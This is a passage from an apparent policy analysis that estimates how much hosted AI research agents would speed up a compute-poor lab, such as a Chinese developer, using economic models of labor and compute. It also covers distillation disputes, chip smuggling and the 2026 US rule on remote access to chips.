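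The choice of benchmark explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, gave Kimi K3 a higher composite score than Claude Fable 5, but they prefer Fable for daily work.

A widely repeated figure of nine months is a forecast of how far Chinese models may fall behind under tighter controls (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

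Observers also disagree about the trend. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States tightened its chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations saw no sign in DeepSeek V4 that the gap was shrinking.

These comparisons are all imperfect. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the best open model may understate what China has. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A lag of three to nine months is a reasonable estimate, and the upper half of that range is more plausible for work that benchmarks don't cover well. The whole range is far below the lag the model predicts for a laboratory that borrows nothing.

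### How Chinese developers kept up

Some of the explanation is good engineering. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of text to the others, and while it runs it keeps a record of the text it has already read. In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses this record and cuts the memory needed to store it by more than 93%. DeepSeek's later V4-Flash model stores many of its numbers in only four or eight bits, and according to Huxiu it needs about a tenth as much memory to run as the previous generation. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thinks a shortage of chips forced Chinese labs to find more efficient forms of attention.

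These savings mostly reduce the hardware needed to run models. That helps with reinforcement learning experiments, where a model has to generate many answers, and it frees chips that would otherwise serve users. It helps much less with pre-training experiments, so a tenfold cut in memory use is equivalent to far less than a tenfold increase in experiment compute.

Chinese labs also share what they find. Within about a year, Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group had all adopted DeepSeek's attention method. Five labs that each have a tenth of the leader's chips and publish everything could together run half as many experiments as the leader, minus any they duplicate. Each would then have far more results to work with than its own chips could produce.

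Chinese labs also learn from American ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how it did it, and the gap closes until the next advance. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and less than five months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design.

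Following takes less compute than leading because the follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. In the earlier example, a laboratory used 10,000 chip-hours on 100 runs to find 40 improvements. A follower that knew which 40 would work could confirm them in 4,000 chip-hours, 40% of the leader's experiment compute, even if its researchers were no better at designing experiments.

But Chinese developers can't be relying on copying alone. Epoch AI suggests allowing about three months for a training run, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the American model it matched. Moonshot may have had time to tune an existing model on the American model's outputs, but probably not to train a new one from scratch. MiniMax's and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments would also make little sense if they could copy every result they needed.

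### The dispute over training on model outputs

A follower can also acquire the finished model's abilities by training on its answers. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since 2024. The agencies said that the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and extracted "capabilities worth billions", and that this allowed DeepSeek to understate its training cost at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own scientific work.

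Epoch AI found that passing DeepSeek-R1's abilities to smaller models saved several times the pre-training compute on one science benchmark and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics benchmark. The evidence is patchier across a broad range of skills, where Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold.

Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for the R1 experiment, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the resulting models can be weak outside the skills they were trained on, and their developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

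At the growth rates used above, saving two-thirds of training compute is worth about five months. That alone could explain much of the difference between the predicted and observed lags.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers also rely heavily on rented and smuggled chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that ending remote access and smuggling, and withdrawing licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips, would widen the US lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. The three sources would therefore provide about half of Chinese companies' compute that year.

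This part of the explanation relies on additional chips, so it isn't evidence that labor can replace them. It means only that K was larger than it looked. The fivefold gap used above already includes these chips, so they can't also explain why the lag is shorter than predicted.

### The claim of four to seven times the efficiency

Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They estimate that at the end of 2025 China had about as much compute as the United States had two years earlier. If half of it served customers, the compute left for training matched the US level of mid-2023, two and a half years earlier. A scaling law that links capability to compute alone would then put Chinese models at least two years behind. CAISI measured a lag of eight months, and Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference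 to efficiency.

A rough reconstruction gives the same range. If an eightfold compute lead is worth two years, US compute grew about 2.8-fold a year. Efficiency made up either 16 months of a two-year gap, which at that rate is equivalent to 4.0 times as much compute, or 22 months of a two-and-a-half-year gap, which is equivalent to 6.7 times as much.

The higher figure, 6.7, excludes the chips that serve Chinese customers but includes those that serve American ones. Anthropic used 40% of its compute to serve customers in 2025. Subtracting the same share from the US total lowers the figure to 4.0.

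Algorithms also improved everywhere during the eight months between the American model and the Chinese one that matched it, which accounts for another factor of two if algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. Chinese laboratories would then be about twice as efficient as American ones at the same date, or 1.4 times as efficient if the true lag is ten months.

Both figures still depend on how each country divides its chips among laboratories. Azhar and Petrovic think China spreads its chips over more laboratories, which would make each Chinese laboratory more efficient than the national totals imply. Parrack's lower ratio for individual laboratories, 3.5 to 1, suggests that they are less efficient than those totals imply.

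Training on the outputs of American models could by itself explain an advantage of 1.4 to 2. Even if better methods were responsible, the figure would measure how much capability a training run produces, not how much chip time a laboratory needs to discover an improvement, so it can't be used to estimate B.

### What the record says about σ

The Chinese record shows that a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips can make much more than a tenth of the leader's progress, as long as it can borrow. This is strong evidence against expecting a shortage of chips alone to keep a recipient far behind. But it is little help in estimating σ. With equal staffs, a laboratory that borrowed nothing would be 15 to 20 months behind even if labor and compute were perfect substitutes. A laboratory that borrowed everything would be 8 to 11 months behind even if σ were zero, or about 6 months at Parrack's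 ratio of 3.5 to 1.

Having more researchers doesn't change the predicted lag much. China trains one and a half to two times as many PhDs in AI-related fields as the United States, and its AI engineers earn only about $57,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). With a fifth of the leader's chips and a σ of 1, doubling the number of researchers would shorten the predicted lag from 18 months to 15. More researchers could explain the Chinese labs' record only if labor could replace chips almost completely.

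Inventions that began in China, such as DeepSeek's attention method, are better evidence because Chinese labs could not have copied them from elsewhere. But Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute. A British visitor to the Chinese labs wrote in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their efficiency gains were genuine, but wondered whether there was more emulation than innovation overall.

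Someone could count the important ideas from each lab and compare the count with the lab's experiment compute. The count would need to correct for Chinese labs publishing more of their work than American labs do.

Recent events won't settle the matter either. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off Chinese labs' access to smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs at the same time (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of chips or a lack of other people's results.

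Reproducing a known result takes reading, inference and coding, but fewer large experiments than finding it did. Labor may therefore replace compute more easily for a lab that is following than for the leading developers, whose research is the source of the estimates of σ. Research agents could help a recipient catch up faster than those estimates suggest without giving it much ability to overtake the leaders.

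### What is left for agents to improve

A shortage of chips may already have led Chinese labs to make some of the compute savings that agents would offer. Several of them accept only changes that improve efficiency by 20% or more, according to Huxiu. Agents have less waste to remove at a lab that already uses its chips carefully.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, agents raised B to 2 by catching bugs and stopping failures early. If the staff already catch the bugs, they need 8,000 chip-hours for the 40 improvements instead of 10,000. Agents can still reduce this to 5,000, but B is only 1.6. If the staff also stop failed runs halfway through, they need 6,000 chip-hours, and B falls to 1.2. For the example recipient with a tenth of the leader's compute and a σ of 0.71, the uplift from agents that also multiply labor by ten falls from 2.9 to 2.4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

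A laboratory can build models that use very little compute and still run its experiments wastefully. DeepSeek's best-known savings come from model design, and they don't show how many of its runs fail. Even the careful experts on TasteVal needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5. A negotiator would learn more from the share of chip time a recipient loses to failed and repeated runs than from how little compute its models use.

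## Calculating the uplift for a recipient

A negotiator can calculate the uplift for a recipient if they know roughly how many chips it has, how many people share them and how much chip time is wasted. The example recipient has as much cognitive labor as the leading developer (L = 1) and a tenth of its experiment compute (K = 0.1). Hosted agents multiply the recipient's labor by ten. They also get 2.3 times as much out of each chip-hour, the multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Opus 5.5. The calculation uses σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4).

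### More labor and better experiments

Without agents, the recipient's output is 0.245, about a quarter of the leader's. The agents change it as follows:

1. Ten times the labor raises output to 0.392, an uplift of 1.60.
2. A B of 2.3 makes 0.1 units of compute do the work of 0.23. The compute term falls from 2.51 to 1.80, its average with a labor term of 1 is 1.40, and output is 0.431. The uplift is 1.76.
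3. With both changes, the labor term is 0.398 and the compute term is 1.80. Their average is 1.099, output is 0.790, and the uplift is 3.2.

The combined uplift is larger than the 2.8 that comes from multiplying the two separate uplifts, because each change makes the other more useful when labor and compute are complements. With the agents, the recipient does about four-fifths as much research as the leader does without them.

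The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

| σ | Ten times the labor | B of 2.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

Even with σ near zero, where extra labor adds nothing, the recipient's research more than doubles.

If half of the recipient's experiment compute goes to large experiments that agents don't improve, B is only 1.4, and at a σ of 0.71 the uplift from both changes falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

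### Ideas get harder to find

An uplift of 3.2 doesn't make algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast forever, because a laboratory that works faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Economists describe this with a law of motion, a formula for how quickly something changes given its present state. Tadepalli uses the standard one:

dA/dt = δ × Y^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant δ only sets the units. Y, the output of the CES function, now stands for research effort instead of progress. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given effort always adds the same amount to A, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before.

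Dividing both sides by A^(1 − β) and adding up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (the sum of Y^λ over time)

where A₀ is efficiency at the start. Suppose that research effort jumps to g times its old path and stays there. Each month then adds g^λ times as much to the sum as it would have. Work done before the jump becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total, so A^β approaches g^λ times what it would have been. Algorithmic efficiency itself therefore approaches

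g^(λ/β) = g^r

times its old path. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research (and has nothing to do with the chip price that r stood for in the regression). Progress speeds up at first, then slows to its old rate, and the recipient keeps a fixed head start.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in three fields by comparing growth in the number of published papers with the pace of software progress. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21.

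The number of papers is a rough measure of research effort. A count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired the residual connections in language models. It also leaves out the chips used for each paper, which probably makes r look too high because experiments have grown.

Ho and Whitfill's other method counts labor and compute directly. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff grew 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, which implies an r of about 0.96. This method matches the CES calculation better because it includes both inputs, but it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would raise r, since its inputs probably grew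 more slowly.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of r could be too low or too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r. But the data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the progress credited to research may have depended on that growth. For a recipient with a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower than any of these estimates.

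### Converting the gain into months

If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a lasting rise of g in research effort is eventually worth

12 × r × ln(g) / ln(3)

months of algorithmic progress. With r between 1.2 and 1.9, an uplift of 1.6 makes algorithms 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as they would have been, which is worth 6 to 10 months. An uplift of 3.2 makes them 4.0 to 9.1 times as efficient, worth 15 to 24 months.

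The recipient reaches these figures gradually. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that, without the agents, the recipient's research effort would have kept growing fast enough to sustain threefold progress.

| Uplift | r | Months gained after 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 1.9 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 3.2 | 1.9 | 14 | 19 | 24 |

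With an uplift of 3.2, a recipient whose chips and staff stay fixed gains 12 to 16 months after two years, compared with 14 to 19 in the table. The speedup is still large relative to the recipient's own pace, because it would have needed 6.4 years to do the same research without agents.

Threefold progress a year is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 3 to 10 times a year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrive at about 3.5. When progress is steady, Cunningham and colleagues show that r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so the pace of progress cancels out of the formula. A lasting rise in effort is therefore worth the time effort would have taken to grow by that much anyway. Since OpenAI's effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, an uplift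 of 3.2 is worth about 12 months, whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year.

The cancellation works only if r and the pace come from the same data. Chan and colleagues combine Ho and Whitfill's r with a newer estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. A negotiator who did the same here would get 9 to 14 months instead of 15 to 24, even though there was no new evidence that the agents are less useful.

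### Training compute still limits the finished model

The finished model's capability also depends on the recipient's training compute, which research agents don't increase. Whitfill and colleagues found some support for predicting capability from training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The support came from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. The length of the tasks a model could complete rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though they don't consider this decisive.

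Because training compute at the frontier also grows about 4.5-fold a year, the gains are smaller when measured against overall progress. An uplift of 3.2 is eventually worth 6 to 10 months of overall frontier progress, and an uplift of 1.6 is worth 3 to 4 months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that software supplies half of all progress, which would make the larger uplift worth 8 to 12 months. Better algorithms do not fully make up for having a tenth of the leader's training compute in any of these cases.

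Some algorithms also need a large training run to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 40 leaves capability at 100, because the recipient lacks the training compute to use the better algorithms. Actual progress is less extreme, but Tadepalli calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' figures that, out of a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. A recipient whose training runs never grow may therefore get much less from its research than g^r implies.

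### The provider speeds up too

The table compares the recipient's uplift with the provider's when each has ten times the labor, B is 2.3, and each side's chips are fixed. The last three columns show the provider's amount of research as a multiple of the recipient's.

| σ | Recipient's uplift | Provider's uplift | Provider's lead if neither uses agents | If only the provider does | If both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
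| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

At a σ of 0.71, the provider's lead is 4.1 before anyone has agents. It rises to 5.5 if the provider shares its agents and to 17.6 if it refuses access. Because the provider will use its agents either way, sharing them reduces its lead by more than two-thirds compared with refusing access, although the recipient still ends up further behind than it started. If the aim is only to slow the recipient's program, the relevant figure is the recipient's own uplift of 3.2.

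The provider may pull ahead faster than the table implies, since it can also buy chips. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. A provider that sustains twice its old pace gains an extra month of progress every month, so it would offset a recipient's head start of 6 to 10 months within 6 to 10 months.

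Some leading developers have better agents than others. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's public models might speed up outside users more than OpenAI's internal models speed up OpenAI. A recipient with access to the best agents could therefore gain on some developers while falling further behind its provider.

### Agents the recipient already has

The calculation so far assumes that the recipient had no agents before the agreement. A Chinese developer today has capable agents, so the fair comparison is between the hosted agents and its own.

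Suppose open models already multiply the recipient's labor by five and use few of its chips, while its researchers still design the experiments. Its output before access is then 0.352 instead of 0.245. Hosted agents raise output to the same 0.790, so the uplift is 2.24. This uplift is eventually worth 11 to 17 months of algorithmic progress, or 4 to 7 months of overall frontier progress.

σ hardly matters in this case. The uplift is 2.3 if σ is 0.5 and 2.1 if σ is 1, because the agreement only doubles the recipient's labor and most of the gain comes from better experiments. What matters is how well the recipient already designs them. If its researchers and local agents together have a B of 1.5, the uplift from hosted agents with a B of 2.3 falls to 1.6. But if the local agents had been occupying a quarter of its chips, and B without access is 1, hosting frees those chips and the uplift rises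 to 2.9.

The advantage may also be brief. If open agents will match today's hosted ones in six months, and the provider doesn't supply better ones in the meantime, the rise in research effort lasts only six months. An uplift of 2.24 over that period puts the recipient 5 to 6 months ahead in algorithmic progress. A year later, the lead shrinks to 2 or 3 months, because the recipient would have found the easiest of those ideas anyway. To get the full g^r, the recipient needs agents that stay better than its own for years.

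A recipient also gains less if it borrows many of its algorithms. If half of its new ideas come from other laboratories' publications, multiplying its own research by 3.2 multiplies the total by only 2.1. The eventual gain is then 10 to 15 months of algorithmic progress instead of 15 to 24. This assumes that agents don't help the recipient copy faster, though they probably would.

### Which input matters most

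The table changes one input at a time from the original case, in which the recipient has no agents before access. The months measure algorithmic progress, and r is 1.2 in every row except the last.

| Input | Range | Uplift | Months eventually gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | | 3.2 | 15 |
| Experimental efficiency multiplier, B | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.8 to 5.4 | 8 to 22 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 4.8 | 12 to 21 |
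| Increase in labor | 3 to 30 times | 2.5 to 3.8 | 12 to 18 |
| Recipient's experiment compute, K | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.2 to 3.9 | 15 to 18 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.96 to 1.9 | 3.2 | 12 to 24 |

B changes the uplift most. The range for B is the 95% interval for one model on a handful of tasks, the range for σ is a judgment, and the range for labor is a guess, so the ranking is imprecise. Still, σ matters less here than it did for labor alone. When the uplift is measured in months, r matters almost as much as B. The recipient's chip count matters least, although negotiators may find it the easiest to argue about.

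A provider that can make only one new measurement should therefore test its agents on experiments like the recipient's, at the largest scale it can manage, against researchers who already use the agents the recipient has. That would narrow the range for B and also deal with the problem of existing agents.

### Common mistakes

Several errors can change the answer by as much as the uncertain inputs do:

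- Using a compute-rich company's uplift for a compute-poor recipient, especially if the company also bought chips while it was speeding up.
- Treating faster engineering as faster research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times.
- Counting the shortage of chips twice. Davidson and Houlden's r has a median of 1.2, like the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, but it already includes a reduction because labor is only one of two inputs. It belongs with an increase in labor. The uplifts of 1.6 and 3.2 already allow for fixed chips, so they need an r without that reduction.
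- Setting months of algorithmic progress against a lag between finished models. A recipient whose models are nine months behind doesn't overtake the leader by gaining 15 months of algorithmic progress, which is worth only about six months of overall progress.
- Taking an r above 1 to mean that the recipient's research will run away. That result requires a laboratory's own discoveries to improve the agents that do its research. Hosted agents improve when the provider's research succeeds, so the recipient gets a runaway loop of its own only if it builds agents good enough to replace them.

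## Judging how long compute scarcity will last

The uplift of 3.2 is calculated for a recipient that never gets more chips. But an access agreement could run for years, and few recipients will go that long without getting more. China's developers can buy domestic chips, smuggle in foreign ones, or rent them abroad, and chip time gets cheaper every year. A negotiator who relies on a shortage of chips needs to estimate how long it will last as well as how severe it is now.

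### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia will make about 6 million, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, has half the rated speed of an H100 and a seventh of that of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips will together match about 750,000 H100s, which is about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute Chinese companies own or rent.

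Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Export controls keep the machines that print the densest chips out of China, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, number formats that use fewer bits, and systems that connect 8,192 chips. It also plans to stack circuits vertically, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, two years after Nvidia's reportedly will. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, to hold back Huawei's output.

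Huawei's output could grow very fast even if it lags Nvidia's by four years. If Huawei makes as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2026, its output will have grown about 25-fold in four years, or 2.2-fold a year. In 2030 alone it would make roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, seven times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's present total. Chinese developers could therefore have many more chips than they do today and still be far behind American developers.

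### Smuggled chips

Smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Licensed sales have added much less. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed those sales in December 2025. One alleged smuggling network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into the country.

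Rental and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A negotiator couldn't have known from import records alone how many of the chips were in China.

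Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implied by OpenAI's data centers, that is almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. The conversion is rough because different chips use different amounts of power.

Money is unlikely to limit chip smuggling. DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can find compute to spend it on, according to Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. Research agents would give such companies a stronger reason to pay smugglers. If agents supply ten times the labor and B is 2.3, the next chip adds 3.7 times as much research for the example recipient as it would without agents. If the recipient used 50,000 smuggled chips for experiments,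 they would add about as much research as 185,000 would without agents.

### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that US export controls barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

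US policy has since both loosened and tightened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have placed some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China by reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, while Congress was considering limits on cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the result "mixed signals". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department later moved to stop sales to Chinese companies' foreign units, which it had left possible for a year. The department let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

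In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). This led to a much stricter rule, which BIS announced on November 16 and put into force on November 19.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the data center will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators also need a license if they start serving such companies after the chips arrive. Those that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

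The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, so the rule affects future chip supply as well as rental.

The rule had an effect almost immediately. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues describe data center operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled at $12.58 billion. At $2.50 an hour each, that would rent about 144,000 H100s for four years. If all of that business was for Chinese customers, they lost the equivalent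 of about 5% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

### Gaps in the rule

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across a data center or a group of linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Fourteen unconnected data centers could each stay below the threshold and together supply more than 10,000 H100s. They would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, but they could run thousands of small experiments at once.

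The rule controls exports, so it doesn't stop Chinese companies from using data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Congress has considered several versions of a Remote Access Security Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the House passed one in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it stalled in the Senate.

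A foreign operator that ignores the February deadline would "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that wants Nvidia's next chips but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users. A company like ByteDance could therefore follow the rule exactly and still increase its compute for experiments, by running its recommendations on rented chips overseas and moving its own chips to research.

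Finally, the license requirement for data centers depends on what the exporter knows. BIS expects companies to investigate who owns their customers, but a customer's name may reveal little, as when ByteDance used chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary. BIS will review applications case by case, so a future administration could approve many without changing the rule.

### China's compute in 2030

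Rhodium Group projects the ratio of US compute to the compute available to Chinese companies under two possible US policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud providers, while the stricter one cuts off rental, smuggling and H200 sales. The projections also depend on how quickly China increases its own chip production.

To show how many chips China would have, the last column of the table converts the ratio to an amount, assuming that US compute doubles every year from 2027 to 2030.

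| US policy | Chinese chip production | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 | China's compute in 2030 (US in 2027 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Weak | 12 times | 17 times | 0.47 |
| Strict | Strong | 12 times | 5 times | 1.6 |
| Looser | Weak | 7 times | 5 times | 1.6 |
| Looser | Strong | 7 times | 3 times | 2.7 |

Even in China's worst scenario, its compute grows almost sixfold in three years. With strict enforcement and weak production, China's compute in 2030 stays below half of the US level in 2027. If production is strong, China passes that level even under strict enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is most likely.

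### Better algorithms

A recipient's compute shortage can also end without more chips if algorithms become more efficient. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years. At that rate, a recipient with a tenth of the chips needed for some capability would have enough after 25 months. Algorithms it learns from other laboratories help as much as its own, and research agents would shorten the wait.

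The pace could be much slower for a recipient with little compute. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the smallest models, the wait would be almost eight years instead of 25 months. The pace for a laboratory with thousands of chips would probably be faster than that. If the recipient's stock of chips also doubled every year, the 25-month wait would fall to 15 months and the longer one to 28 months.

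Better algorithms weaken an agreement that limits chips to keep the recipient below a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to build research agents as good as today's hosted ones. As algorithms improve, a recipient that obeys a limit of 10,000 chips can do more with those chips every year. Better algorithms don't help the recipient catch up with a leader that has them too.

### A recipient whose compute doubles every year

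The table shows the example recipient's research output if it starts with a K of 0.1, doubles its experiment compute every year and keeps its own staff constant. Doubling every year is slightly slower than the growth in Huawei's output implied by Somala and Bye's forecast. The table uses a σ of 0.71, and K and output are measured against the leader's at the start of the agreement.

| Years since the start | K | Without agents | Ten times the labor and a B of 2.3 | Unlimited labor and a B of 2.3 |
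|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 5.8 | 20.8 |

With unlimited labor, output is proportional to compute, so both double every year. The shortage of chips sets the pace of research but never stops it. Without agents, each doubling of compute raises output by a smaller percentage than the one before, from 61% in the first year to 40% in the fourth, because the staff can't make full use of the new chips.

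Without agents, the recipient takes 3.3 years to reach the leader's original pace of research. With ten times the labor and a B of 2.3, it takes five months. If its new chips arrive once a year, the recipient with agents does as much research in the first four years as the leader would have done in 8.2 years at its original pace, compared with 2.1 years without agents.

If σ is 0.5, the agents add more to the recipient's output as it gets more chips. Ten times the labor initially raises output by only 9%, but as the recipient's chips double each year, the same increase in labor multiplies output by 1.7 after three years and 2.2 after four. A negotiator who tested the agents only at the start would see almost none of this uplift and might conclude that they were safe to provide.

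Tighter enforcement could reduce K instead. If the United States cut off all smuggled and rented chips and this halved the recipient's compute to 0.05, its output with agents would be 0.44. That is well below 0.79 but 1.8 times what it produced without agents before the cut, so in this example the agents more than make up for the lost compute.

All of these figures use raw compute. The recipient's K would fall every year if it were counted in near-frontier experiments, because the training compute of frontier models grows faster than the recipient's stock of chips.

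### What remains after access ends

After a provider withdraws its agents, the recipient can still apply what it learned to chips that arrive later. Suppose the recipient has two years of access with an uplift of 3.2, and r is 1.2. The table compares how efficient its algorithms are with how efficient they would have been without access. In one case, the recipient's own research effort would have grown fast enough to sustain threefold progress a year. In the other, its chips and staff stay fixed until the new chips arrive.

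| When the new chips arrive | Efficiency gain if research effort keeps growing | Efficiency gain if chips and staff stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| As access ends | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| A year later | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Two years later | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

If 100,000 chips arrive as access ends, the recipient can use them to train a model that would otherwise have taken 290,000 to 350,000 chips. The advantage fades more slowly for a recipient with a fixed stock of chips, because it would have taken longer to find the same methods through its own research.

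The gains would be smaller if methods from small experiments didn't carry over to a large training run. But agents would also leave a long list of ideas that the recipient hadn't had enough chips to test. Some of these ideas might be worth far more at scale, as the transformer was. Once the chips arrived, the recipient could test the most promising ones first, using code the agents had already written.

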